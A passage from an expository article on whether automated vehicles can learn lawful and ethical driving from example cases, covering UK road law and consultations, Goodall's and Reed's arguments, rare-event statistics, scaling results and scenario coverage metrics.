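# Learning correct driving behaviour from example cases: coverage, principles and explanation

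## What it means to learn correct driving from cases

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose sensors and software do all of the driving, at least on some roads and in some conditions. Cruise control and lane-keeping aids do not count, since a person still watches the road and is responsible for what the car does. The software has to turn a stream of sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration. To make it do this, engineers can either write down what the vehicle should do, as rules or as a formula to maximise, or collect many examples of driving and train a learning system on them.

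Examples work well for teaching a car to stay in its lane, but it is much less clear that they can teach it normatively correct behaviour. Such behaviour is what law and ethics require of a driver in a given situation, rather than what drivers usually do. In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) doubted that a vehicle could deduce it from training cases, and they named three difficulties that any attempt would have to overcome. The doubt came partly from people close to the industry, including researchers from Jaguar Land Rover and the Dutch research organisation TNO.

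### Cases, labels and training

A case is a traffic situation paired with what a driver did in it, or with what somebody judged to be the right behaviour. For example, a car approaches a crossing at 25 miles per hour, a pedestrian stands near the kerb, and the driver slows down. Cases can come from recordings, simulators or written descriptions. The label indicates to the learning system which behaviour is good, or how good it is. Sometimes the driver's own action serves as the label, which means assuming that the driver acted correctly.

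Recordings seldom come with reliable labels. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, describes how researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute fitted ordinary cars with sensors and searched the data for near-crashes. The search repeatedly turned up a safe manoeuvre called a "flying pass", in which a driver approaches a stopped queue at speed and then cuts abruptly into an empty turning lane. This often looked the same as a near-crash in the sensor data, so the researchers had to watch video of the drivers' faces for signs of alarm to tell the two apart.

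Most learning systems for driving are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. In imitation learning, the network receives the situation from a case and outputs an action, and a training program measures how far that action lies from the one the driver took. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that shrinks the gap, and repeats this over all the cases many times. In symbols, it looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

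$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),\,a_i\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of cases, $s_i$ is the situation in case $i$, $a_i$ is what the driver did, $\pi_\theta(s_i)$ is what the network would do, and $\ell$ measures the difference. An early project at Carnegie Mellon University, ALVINN, worked in this way: as Goodall reports, a simple network picked up how to steer from two minutes of a person's driving.

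That expression has no term for whether $a_i$ was a good action. If the recorded drivers roll through stop signs, a network that does the same has a low error. Any information about right and wrong has to enter earlier, when somebody chooses whose driving to record and which recordings to discard.

A developer can instead collect ratings. People score several possible behaviours in a situation or pick the one they prefer. The developer then fits a preference model to these judgements and uses it to score any behaviour. Raters can mark down something that most drivers do, or approve an action that nobody in the recordings took. However, the system also learns from the raters' disagreements and mistakes.

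Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. A simulated car tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each, and adjusts its weights to collect more reward over time. It can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone. But someone has to write the reward and decide how much a ten-second delay counts against a small added risk to a cyclist. So none of the methods produces a standard of correct driving from raw traffic data alone.

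### Typical driving and correct driving

British law distinguishes the two. The Road Traffic Act 1988, which Reed and colleagues quote, measures a driver against an imagined "competent and careful driver". Under section 3ZA, a person drives without due care and attention if their driving falls below what one would expect of such a driver. Under section 2A, the driving is dangerous if it falls far below that level and the danger would be obvious to a competent and careful driver. Neither definition refers to how most people drive. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes the standard as the legal benchmark for assessing human driving.

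Parliament has also applied the benchmark to automated vehicles. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the Secretary of State to prepare principles meant to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In June 2026 the government published a draft for consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), and proposed requiring the same level of safety as such drivers, not a higher one. It stressed that this is already safer than the average driver, because the average includes competent drivers who are not always careful, as well as impaired, distracted and intoxicated drivers. A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving systems, which could come into force in early 2027, contains the same standard.

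The difference between an average driver and a careful and competent one affects how safety figures can be read. The consultation cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless vehicles in the United States, reporting 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. The government takes this as evidence that such vehicles do better than an average human driver. Whether they match a careful and competent driver is harder to measure, because there is no agreed definition of one. When the government asked in 2025 what careful and competent driving consists of, people listed behaviours such as good vehicle control, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting well with others and adapting to conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, has tried a more concrete definition, which is a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

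A large sample of ordinary traffic reflects average driving, which includes a great deal of speeding. The more faithfully a network imitates this sample, the more of the speeding it reproduces.

### Why written rules leave gaps

If examples include drivers' bad habits, one might prefer to write the rules down. Reed and colleagues tested that idea on two situations, exceeding the speed limit and mounting the kerb. They took both from a consultation opened in 2018 by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which review the law for government.

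An American experiment described in the consultation paper by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission suggests that even a speed limit is hard to program. A person who had been asked to keep to the limit drove for just over an hour while a computer logged the speed, and 52 programmers then wrote code to count the violations. Some followed the letter of the law, some its intent, and some had further guidelines. Their programs counted anywhere from 0 to 932 offences in the same drive. Much of the spread came from how much tolerance the programmers allowed and how they decided when one offence ended and the next began, both of which the rule leaves open.

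British police guidance suggests a fixed penalty only once a driver exceeds the speed limit by 10% plus 2 mph, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. The Commissions asked whether an automated vehicle might deliberately use that margin, for instance to finish overtaking and avoid a collision, or to avoid braking sharply where a lower limit begins. The company Amey gave the example of a car that is overtaking a lorry on a two-lane motorway when it detects another lorry broken down in the outside lane. The car may have to speed up to get past in time. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety rejected this reasoning. It argued that the vehicle should never get into such a position, and that the police margin exists because of the limits of measuring equipment and a focus on serious offenders. Transport Systems Catapult, a technology centre, added that manufacturers would compete for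 customers until any tolerance had become the new limit.

Of the 178 responses to the consultation, 123 addressed speeding, according to the full analysis by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission. About 60 respondents thought an automated vehicle should never speed, and a similar number thought speeding might sometimes be acceptable. The RAC, a motoring organisation, had polled 2,201 motorists, of whom 85% supported exceeding the limit within the police margin in the interests of safety and 68% supported it merely to keep traffic flowing. Motorists and safety groups would therefore label speeding cases quite differently for a learning system.

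Mounting the kerb is more complicated, because the law contains an exception. Section 34 of the Road Traffic Act makes it an offence to drive on a footpath without lawful authority. Subsection 4 then protects a driver who proves to the court that the purpose was "saving life or extinguishing fire or meeting any other like emergency". The Highway Code, the official guide for road users, advises drivers to "avoid" mounting the kerb when they make way for an emergency vehicle, and the Commissions pointed out that advising against something differs subtly from forbidding it. They identified three reasons why a careful and law-abiding driver might still do it. The 124 respondents who took up the question were not equally impressed by them:

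| Reason for mounting the kerb | Respondents expressly in favour (of 124) |
|---|---|
| To let an emergency vehicle pass | 70 (56%) |
| To avoid a collision | 64 (52%) |
| To keep traffic flowing | 46 (37%) |

Supporters mostly argued that an automated vehicle should have the same options as a human driver. Opponents worried about pedestrians. Transport Systems Catapult expected swerving to be the best course only extremely rarely where the limit is 30 miles per hour, and warned that a vehicle's sensors might miss somebody stepping out of a building or a garden. In a small poll by Disability Equality Scotland, 80% (28 people) wanted an outright ban. These respondents chose to take part, so the percentages are weak evidence of public opinion, but the responses do show that informed people disagree about the correct behaviour.

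The emergency exception also poses a timing problem. A human driver swerves first and proves the emergency to a court later, but an automated vehicle has to determine from sensor data, before it swerves, that the situation counts as an emergency. Reed and colleagues repeat the Law Commission's observation that very little case law exists on what the exception covers. Court-decided cases are therefore scarce too, and recording more traffic would not produce more of them.

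The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2019), the official summary of the responses, concluded that a digital highway code with a precise rule for every situation is "not possible" because nobody can predict every future scenario. Reed and colleagues agree. They want public bodies to set an ethical goal function instead, which is a formula that scores possible actions by the values society wants respected.

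The 2024 Act has not removed the tension between safety and legality. To pass its self-driving test, a vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally", and the first of ten draft principles listed in a legal summary on Mondaq is that vehicles should follow traffic laws when using the road. In Amey's motorway example, the safe action and the legal action may differ. The final text could still allow for such cases. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) gave 9 September 2026 as the closing date of the consultation and expects the statement to reach Parliament in 2027.

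### The three difficulties

Reed and colleagues found rules too coarse, but they also rejected the opposite solution, in which the vehicle deduces correct behaviour from a large number of training cases. They list three "extremely challenging practical difficulties" with it.

- **Coverage.** Developers would have to collect "a sufficient quantity and quality of scenarios" for the right behaviours to emerge. Collisions are rare and sit in the tail of the distribution of driving, and "no training data set can exhaust all possibilities".
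- **Principles.** Even if developers managed this, which the group thinks unlikely, the vehicle "will not derive the values or ethical principles" behind the behaviour. It therefore has no principles to apply in new situations.
- **Explanation.** A system that has deduced its driving from examples "cannot 'explain' or 'justify' its decisions or actions", which causes trouble when a manufacturer has to account for an incident or when the parties dispute liability.

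These claims differ in kind, and the one about coverage is a matter of degree. No data set covers every possible situation, but neither does any human driver's experience, and some humans drive well. The important factors are how often a vehicle meets a situation unlike its cases, how badly it then behaves, and how much the first two improve as developers add cases. Researchers can measure all three, and the results can change from year to year.

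The claims about principles and explanation, by contrast, are claims of impossibility. On principles, the group explicitly grants the developer a sufficient supply of cases and holds that it would not help. Such a claim is much stronger but also easier to refute, since a single learned system that did the supposedly impossible thing would disprove it. It is less absolute than it sounds, though, because the group later supports it with an analysis of the "state-of-the-art" AI of 2020, according to which "current systems" could neither learn human values from behaviour or feedback nor apply them to new situations. That finding is limited to the systems of the time, so later ones need to be tested separately.

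The force of the objection also depends on what "derive" means. A network might behave in unfamiliar situations as a sound principle would require without being able to state the principle. Someone else might extract the principle from the same cases and give it to the vehicle in writing. Either result would meet part of the objection. "Explain" and "justify" also differ. An explanation is an account of what caused the vehicle to act as it did, while a justification is an account of why the action was right or permissible by some stated standard. A crash investigator could justify a swerve from the recorded positions of the cars without knowing what happened inside the network, and an accurate explanation of a swerve can show that it had no justification.

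Some developers shared the worry about opacity. In its response to the Law Commissions, the company Propelmee described training-based approaches as "inherently inscrutable". It gave the example of a car that learns to drive from a person's steering corrections, which are not stored, so nobody can inspect the cases afterwards either.

### Goodall's three phases

Seven years before Reed and colleagues, Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia, had proposed a route that uses cases without relying on them alone. His subject was narrower, namely how a vehicle should behave when it cannot avoid a crash. He imagines a two-lane bridge on which an oncoming bus veers into the vehicle's lane. The vehicle can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past on the right, which ends well if the bus corrects its course and very badly if it does not. To compare such options,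 a primitive program could compute for each trajectory

$$f(X)=\sum_{x\in X} s(x)\,P(x\mid X)$$

where $X$ is the set of outcomes that the trajectory might have, $P(x\mid X)$ is the probability of outcome $x$, and $s(x)$ is its severity. The vehicle would choose the trajectory with the lowest total. Goodall regards the probabilities as the technically hard part and the severities as the morally hard part, because $s$ has to put deaths, injuries and property damage on one scale. Dollar values give ugly results. A vehicle that minimised cost would steer towards the motorcyclist who wears a helmet and spare the one who does not.

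His first phase therefore consists of open, widely agreed rules: injury is preferable to death, property damage is preferable to injury, and vulnerable road users come first. Developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists would agree on them together. Where the rules conflict or give no answer, the vehicle brakes and evades.

The second phase adds a neural network, which engineers train on simulations and on recordings of crashes and near-crashes. People score the possible actions and results as more or less ethical, with more time to decide than a driver has during a crash. The rules from the first phase still limit what the network can do, and the network handles situations the rules don't cover. In a third phase, software would extract rules from the trained network and express them in ordinary language, so that engineers could understand why a vehicle acted as it did and correct its behaviour.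 Goodall wrote that the software for the second phase did not yet exist and that rule extraction was still at the research stage.

He wanted scores from people, not just recordings of them, because he saw a risk that a system learning by observation would pick up how humans behave "rather than what they believe". For example, a driver might push a neighbouring car into oncoming traffic to save himself, which is realistic but which few people would defend on reflection. A network that imitated such drivers would copy their instinctive reaction but not the regret they felt later. Having people score cases at leisure is meant to capture what they believe, but it does so only if their considered scores reflect what they think is right.

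Goodall also warned that an algorithm trained on too narrow a set of cases can learn morals that nobody intended, "similar to an extremist". Reed and colleagues stress the situations for which the vehicle has learned nothing. Goodall's concern goes further, because his network has learned the wrong thing and applies it with no sign of trouble. His boundary rules exist largely to catch this. He also worried about deliberate distortion, since a manufacturer has a commercial reason to favour the people inside its cars, and a preference hidden in a network might be discovered only through crash statistics gathered over a long period.

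Goodall was more hopeful than Reed and colleagues about what learning can achieve in principle. He thought a computer could identify the components of ethics from examples without anybody spelling them out, much as translation software improved once it learned from texts instead of experts' rules. He also treated the lack of explanations as a problem for further research. Reed and colleagues dismissed the possibility that a computer could learn ethics this way, and the possibility that further research could supply the missing explanations.

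### Learned end to end, or hybrid

Goodall's second phase is an early plan for what is now called a hybrid system, in which explicit rules or goals supervise the learned parts of the vehicle. In the version that Reed and colleagues describe, deep learning (the training of large neural networks) handles object recognition and routine control, where examples are plentiful. Symbolic algorithms, which are human-written statements that a program can apply step by step, keep the behaviour within limits such as those of traffic law. An end-to-end system uses one learned model to get from sensor data to the planned path or the controls, as ALVINN did on a small scale. The two designs overlap, because a developer can train a network end to end and still check its chosen path against rules before the car moves.

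The regulators of 2026 assume that vehicles will learn from cases. In its consultation, the British government hopes that vehicles' "training on extensive driving data" will help make roads safer. The draft British principles concentrate on behaviours that an assessor can test, and the draft UN regulation would require from the manufacturer both a structured safety case, with claims, arguments and evidence, and an evaluation of its test methods. As the government describes them, both sets of requirements concern how the vehicle drives and how the manufacturer can show that it is safe, so a developer could try to meet them with either design. FiveAI, a British developer, had asked for much the same in its answer to the Law Commissions. It wanted the authorities to set what a vehicle must achieve, such as a ceiling on the risk to pedestrians, and leave open how the vehicle achieves it.

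## How rare the decisive cases are

How many cases a developer has to collect depends on how rare the important ones are, and some simple arithmetic gives an idea of the scale. Suppose that one kind of case turns up at random, on average $r$ times per mile. A fleet that drives $m$ miles then expects $rm$ examples of it. The actual number depends on luck, and the chance of seeing none is

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-rm}$$

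as long as the events are independent of each other and the rate stays constant. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. If a kind of case occurs once in a billion miles and the fleet drives exactly a billion miles, it expects one example, but there is still a 37% chance that it has none.

### A thousand kinds of rare event

If 1,000 different kinds of dangerous event each occur once in a billion miles, together they occur once per million miles. A fleet that has driven 100 million miles will have encountered about 100 of these events. For any single kind, $rm$ is 0.1, so the chance that the fleet has never encountered it is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%. The fleet will therefore have encountered only about 95 of the 1,000 kinds, a few of them more than once. The next event has about a 90% chance of being a new kind.

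More driving helps, but slowly:

| Miles driven | Events met | Kinds met (of 1,000) | Chance that the next event is of a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100 | 95 | 90% |
| 271 million | 271 | 238 | 76% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 632 | 37% |
| 3 billion | 3,000 | 950 | 5% |

The kinds and their rates are invented, but the mileage is real. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In an earlier update, it gave its pace as over 4 million miles a week. At 4 million a week, the fleet would need about another 13 years to reach 3 billion miles, or less if it keeps growing. About four times a week, it would meet an event that occurs once in a million miles. Consistent with this, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) mentions weekly "one in a million events". But even a fleet of this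 size has very little experience with any particular event that occurs once in a billion miles.

Even events that occur once in a billion miles are routine across a whole country. American vehicles covered nearly 3 trillion miles in 2009, according to the table in Goodall's paper, so an event that rare would happen about 3,000 times a year. If automated vehicles took over most of that driving, each of the 1,000 kinds would come up about eight times a day.

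### Estimating what the fleet has not met

On real roads nobody knows how many kinds of event there are or how often each occurs. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, needs neither number. It takes $N_1$, the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once so far, and divides it by $N$, the number of all events:

$$P(\text{next event is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

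In the example, the chance that a given kind has turned up exactly once is $rm\,e^{-rm}$, or about 0.09. About 90 of the 1,000 kinds are therefore one-offs, and dividing 90 by the 100 events gives nine in ten, as before. A record full of one-offs suggests that many kinds have yet to appear. If everything in the record has happened five times, it is probably close to complete.

The method also works when some kinds are much more common than others. If kind $i$ occurs at rate $r_i$, then

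$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_1]}{\mathbb{E}[N]}=\frac{\sum_i r_i m\,e^{-r_i m}}{\sum_i r_i m}=\frac{\sum_i r_i\,e^{-r_i m}}{\sum_i r_i}$$

The expression on the right multiplies each kind's share of all events by the chance that the fleet has not met that kind yet. The sum of these products is exactly the chance that the next event is of a new kind.

This is a share of future events, which can be very different from the share of kinds. If the example also included ten common kinds, each occurring once in a million miles, the fleet would encounter about 1,100 events in 100 million miles, 1,000 of them from the common kinds. About 90 kinds would still have occurred only once. The estimate would drop to 8%, so about 92% of future events should be of kinds the fleet has already encountered. But it would have encountered only about 105 of the 1,010 kinds. A developer could truthfully report coverage of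 either 92% or 10%. Which figure matters more depends on how much harm the rare kinds do, which neither figure measures.

The estimate has two weaknesses. First, someone has to decide which events are of the same kind, and a finer classification produces more one-offs and a worse result. Second, it assumes that future driving will resemble past driving. Waymo's 271 million miles come from Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and the company notes that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall. For events that only happen on snow, $m$ is close to zero however far the fleet has driven elsewhere, and counting one-offs in Phoenix would not show this.

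### Miles that prove safety

Many of the mileage figures in this debate concern something else, namely how far a vehicle has to drive before its record proves that it crashes less often than people do. If human drivers crash once every $D$ miles, a vehicle that is no better than they are has a chance of $e^{-m/D}$ of driving $m$ miles without a crash. This falls to 1% when $m$ is about 4.6 times $D$. Goodall's table, which builds on a calculation by Smith, applies this to American data from 2009:

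| | Miles per crash, human drivers | Crash-free miles needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All vehicles, all crashes | 160,000 | 725,000 |
| All vehicles, fatal crashes | 65 million | 300 million |
| Heavy trucks, all crashes | 567,000 | 2.6 million |
| Heavy trucks, fatal crashes | 52 million | 241 million |

These distances are minimums because they assume no crashes of the kind being measured. By the same method, a single fatal crash would raise the 300 million miles to about 430 million. Kalra and Paddock published their estimates two years after Goodall, and these are still cited. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) cites them and puts the required distance at hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

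When Goodall wrote, no automated vehicle had driven any of these distances unassisted. Waymo's vehicles have since driven several hundred times the distance given for all crashes. Statistical comparison has also required less driving than the largest figures suggest, because a big difference in crash rates shows up sooner than a small one. Waymo calculates that its vehicles have had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95%. This implies about 3 crashes instead of an expected 58.

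These are the company's own calculations, but an outside study has checked part of them. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* cites a study in which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research body of American motor insurers, examined 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers, although Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than theirs. Clubic adds that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, which is roughly what one would expect from Goodall's figure of 300 million.

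A fleet can show that it is safer than the average driver without having met many rare kinds of event. If the invented fleet has driven 725,000 miles without crashing, it has shown with 99% confidence that it crashes less often than people do, but there is a 48% chance that it has not met any of the rare dangerous events.

A good safety record still limits how often unfamiliar events can end badly, because the resulting crashes count towards the overall rate. If every rare event in the example ended in injury, those events alone would cause one injury crash per million miles. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles from all causes, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. So either Waymo's cars meet rare dangerous events less often than the invented fleet does, or they get through many of them without injury, presumably including some of kinds they had never met.

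### Examples that teach a behaviour

The number of examples a network needs before it behaves well is not fixed. If it needed 100 examples of a case that occurs once in a billion miles, the fleet would have to drive about 100 billion miles to collect them. But it may need none if the right response is simply to brake early, which it has already learned from other cases.

Human learners suggest that the number can be very low. Liu and Feng point out that people usually learn to drive in less than 100 hours. At 30 miles per hour, 100 hours is 3,000 miles, and a learner who drove that far would have a 0.3% chance of meeting even one of the rare events in the example. People still get through many rare events by applying what they know about roads, objects and other people. The argument about coverage depends on whether a network trained on driving cases can do the same, which we can't determine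 from mileage alone.

Liu and Feng do explain why simply adding miles teaches a network so slowly. At each step of training, the program estimates from a sample of cases in which direction to shift the weights. Liu and Feng divide the cases into normal ones, whose contributions cancel out on average, and critical ones such as crashes and near misses, which contain all the useful information about safety. The normal cases still add random noise. Suppose that a share $\rho$ of the cases is critical, and compare the usual estimate with one that sets the contribution of every normal case to zero. Both give the right direction on average, but their variances, which measure how much they scatter around it, satisfy

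$$\sigma^2_{\text{critical only}} \le \rho\,\sigma^2_{\text{all cases}}$$

If one case in a million is critical, the usual estimate has at least a million times the variance, so the developer would need a million times as many cases for the same precision. This is the "curse of rarity". Liu and Feng distinguish it from the better-known curse of dimensionality, which concerns the number of possible situations. Rarity would be a problem even if there were only one kind of critical event.

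The factor of a million depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the noise is as large in critical cases as in normal ones, which Liu and Feng consider likely mainly at the start of training. The second is that normal cases contribute nothing to safety on average. This seems too pessimistic, since a network that brakes smoothly behind a slowing lorry has learned part of what it needs in an emergency. Liu and Feng themselves list reasoning from normal events to rare ones as a possible solution.

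Another option is to train only on critical events, but the developer has to identify them first. Crashes alone would not be enough, because the network also needs near misses to learn how a crash can be avoided. Liu and Feng also wrote in 2022 that automated vehicles were still significantly less safe than human drivers. The insurers' study contradicts that for the areas where Waymo drives, so the rarity of critical events has evidently not been an insurmountable obstacle there.

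### How performance grows with data

Researchers can also measure directly how much a driving network improves with more training data. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) did this for a network that learns by imitation to drive from camera images. It used open-loop tests, which compare the planned path with a recording, and closed-loop tests, in which the network drives a simulated car and its actions affect what happens next. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025), a later paper on the same subject, summarises the result as roughly log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the data brought about the same improvement. Developers therefore have to collect ever more cases for each further improvement of the same size.

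*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) varied the amount of computation used in training instead. The number of closed-loop failures fell as a power law:

$$\text{failures} \propto C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the computation and $\alpha$ says how steep the decline is. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, halving the failures would take four times the computation, and if it were 0.2, it would take 32 times. Open-loop and closed-loop results improved together, whereas earlier studies, which compared different models with each other, had found that a good open-loop score did not carry over to actual driving.

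These curves are encouraging because they show no point where improvement suddenly stops, but they average over test situations, and common situations dominate the average unless testers deliberately add rare ones. In the invented fleet with ten common and 1,000 rare kinds, a network could improve steadily for 100 million miles by getting better at the common ones. One would also expect a smooth curve if the frequencies of the different kinds were spread over many orders of magnitude, since each tenfold increase in driving would then add examples of rarer kinds.

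The choice of cases matters as well as their number. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), an earlier study by Zheng and colleagues found that adding rare scenarios improved a driving network more than adding randomly sampled ones. Liu and Feng's analysis predicts this result. This greater improvement is why developers search their recordings for rare cases or simulate them.

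### Why the kinds multiply

A figure like 1,000 kinds is easy to reach. With 10 combinations of weather and light, 10 road layouts, and 10 things another road user might do, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. If dangerous events happen once in a million miles overall and are spread evenly, each combination occurs once in a billion miles, as in the example. Adding 10 types of road surface would make 10,000 combinations, each occurring once in 10 billion miles. The fleet would meet just as many events as before, but nearly all of them would be new. In reality, some combinations are much rarer than others.

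This is the curse of dimensionality. According to Liu and Feng, if we know only that a function of $d$ variables changes gradually, we have to check it at about $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ points, where $\varepsilon$ is the error we will tolerate. With an error of 0.1, three variables need about 1,000 points and six need about a million.

A network does not have to learn every combination separately. If rain lengthens the braking distance in the same way on every road, the network can learn about rain once and about roundabouts once, and then combine the two. With perfect recombination, it would need closer to 10 + 10 + 10 lessons than 1,000. Problems arise when a combination behaves differently from its parts. Low sun and a wet surface are each harmless on most roads, but together they can create glare that hides a lane marking or a cyclist.

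### What coverage measures leave out

Developers and regulators need a way to tell whether a database of scenarios is good enough to base tests on. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) proposed four measures of coverage. All three work at TNO, as did two of Reed's co-authors. They start from the vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for, such as motorways in daylight. They sort scenarios into categories, for example "cut-in in front of ego vehicle" (the ego vehicle is the one whose view the data represent), and attach tags such as "truck" or "decelerating".

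Their tag-based measure checks whether every tag occurs often enough in every category:

$$\text{Coverage}(n)=\frac{1}{n\,|L|\,|C|}\sum_{l\in L}\sum_{c\in C}\min\big(n,\,N(l,c)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the set of tags, $C$ is the set of categories, and $N(l,c)$ is the number of scenarios in category $c$ with tag $l$. The measure reaches 100% when every tag-category pair has at least $n$ scenarios. The other three measures, which are based on the recordings, are the share of recorded time that falls within at least one scenario, the share of relevant road users who take part in at least one, and the share of the time these users are relevant that they spend in at least one.

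De Gelder and colleagues tried this on more than 40,000 kilometres of driving that drones filmed on German motorways. With 10 categories and 18 tags, they found over 200,000 scenarios, and every tag appeared at least 10 times in every category, so coverage for $n = 10$ was 100%. But the scenarios accounted for only about 75% of the recorded time. Adding one more category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would have raised that share to 100%.

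The last step shows how much the score depends on the categories. De Gelder and colleagues themselves point out that two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would cover all the time in any recording while missing nearly everything that matters. False detections can also raise the score. Because the tag-based measure is calculated for each tag separately, a database can score 100% with plenty of cut-ins in rain and plenty at night, but none on a rainy night.

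More fundamentally, these measures compare a database with a list that people drew up. De Gelder and colleagues wanted a score that can reach 100% in practice, which requires a finite list, and anything missing from the list cannot lower the score. A Good-Turing estimate instead uses the scenarios that appear only once to estimate what is still missing. The two approaches would work well together, but both depend on how people describe a scenario. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of methods for finding dangerous test cases, similarly concludes that when programs group scenarios automatically, the groups represent the possible situations well only if the chosen list of features is complete.

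### When the features are moral

Engineers can draw up a plausible list of the features that matter for physical danger, such as positions, speeds, road surface and visibility, but they can't be sure which features matter for normatively correct behaviour. For example, a car could edge past a red light to clear the lane for the vehicle behind it in two scenes with identical positions and speeds. In one scene the vehicle behind is an ambulance on an emergency call, and in the other it is a delivery van in a hurry. Reed and colleagues use the ambulance case as an example of human drivers using discretion, even though the rules require them to stop. If a database records both vehicles as "van, stationary, 2 metres behind", the scenes will appear to be duplicates, though the right behaviour may differ.

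A developer can add "emergency vehicle" to the list, but it is hard to know where to stop. Goodall asks whether it matters if the bus in his bridge example is empty or has one, two or three passengers, and whether they are adults or children. He writes that ethics is not yet advanced enough to settle this. Ten such yes-or-no features would split each of the 1,000 kinds of event into 1,024 variants, about a million in total, each occurring roughly once in a trillion miles. After 100 million miles the fleet would have met about 100 events, nearly all of them different variants. Most of the ten features may well make no moral difference, in which case the developer could merge variants again. But the developer would have to know which features are irrelevant, and people disagree about that.

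*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) addresses the same problem from an engineering perspective. It describes a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck approaching from behind, and argues that whether this is correct depends on how much it endangers others and on what the specification forbids. It calls yes-or-no correctness "a concept defined by its exceptions", many of which involve individual values. The paper therefore measures safety instead of verifying correctness. Its main measure is the time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to hit each other if they carried on as they were. It then estimates how often this time falls below a threshold in normal traffic.

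Searching for near-collisions is a sensible way to find dangerous events, but it works poorly for moral ones. For example, a car waiting at a red light with an ambulance behind it is not about to collide with anything. The search would miss this scene, and the developer would never learn that the recordings contained a decisive case.

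## How developers find, make and repair cases

Driving more miles fills the gaps in a set of cases slowly, so developers also target the cases they lack. They can search existing recordings, build a missing case in a simulator, or wait until a car fails on the road and repair whatever caused the failure.

### Searching the recordings

A fleet records far more video than people can watch, so a program has to pick out the promising parts, a process engineers call mining. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such search step by step. The researchers, from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the automated-vehicle company Motional, used recordings from Motional's cars in several American cities, including Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Boston.

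Motional's engineers had already filtered the recordings for their own purposes. The remaining recordings were split into 30-second clips. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a vision-language model (a neural network that takes in images and outputs text), used the front-camera video to score each clip's difficulty from 1, for ordinary driving, to 10, for very hard or rare situations. It also assigned each clip a category from a fixed list that included roadworks, vulnerable road users and conditions that impair the sensors.

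Human experts saw only the clips that scored 5 or higher. They confirmed 81.72% as real long-tail cases and discarded the rest. In each confirmed clip, they marked the moment that required a driving decision and kept the 10 seconds before and after it. The resulting set has 20,000 clips, a little over 100 hours of driving. If every confirmed clip ended up in the set, the experts looked at about 24,500 candidates, or roughly 200 hours of video, which a small team can manage.

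A clip of an odd sight qualified only if something in the scene made the car brake, yield, stop or change lanes. This condition saves a lot of effort because many strange things on the street don't affect driving, such as a man in a dinosaur costume who stays on the pavement.

### What the filter misses

The 81.72% is the share of the model's picks that the experts accepted. It doesn't measure how many good cases the search missed among the clips that scored 4 or lower. The search found most of the long-tail cases if the recordings contained 25,000, but only a tenth if they contained 200,000, and the experts could have accepted 81.72% of the picks either way. To estimate how many cases the search missed, experts would have to watch a random sample of the low-scoring clips. If one in a thousand of those clips is a real long-tail case, they would have to watch more than eight hours of video,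 on average, to find one.

The design causes some omissions. The model scored only the front-camera view, so it could not detect an ambulance waiting behind the car. The fixed list of categories leaves out anything nobody thought to list, as do the coverage measures of de Gelder and colleagues.

Read literally, the condition about the car's behaviour excludes clips in which the car should have reacted to something and did not. For example, a car that drives past a stopped school bus at a steady speed has not braked, yielded, stopped or changed lanes. The search is therefore good at finding difficulties that the driver or the software noticed, but poor at finding those they overlooked, which probably include some of the worst mistakes. A developer could add a search based on the law that finds every clip with a school bus's stop sign in view, whatever the car did, but somebody would first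 have to think of school buses.

A clip can pass every stage without any assessment of whether the driving in it was good. Gemini explained each decision after being given the path the car went on to take. Huang and colleagues call these accounts explanations of observed decisions and do not claim that the decisions were the best available.

### Building cases in a simulator

If the recordings don't contain a case, a developer can make it. In the simplest method, the developer takes a recorded scene, replaces the road users with simulated ones and changes a detail, such as having a cyclist set off half a second earlier or making the road wet. The car's software then drives a simulated car through the altered scene. One recording can yield thousands of variants, most of them harmless, so developers use a program to look for the dangerous ones.

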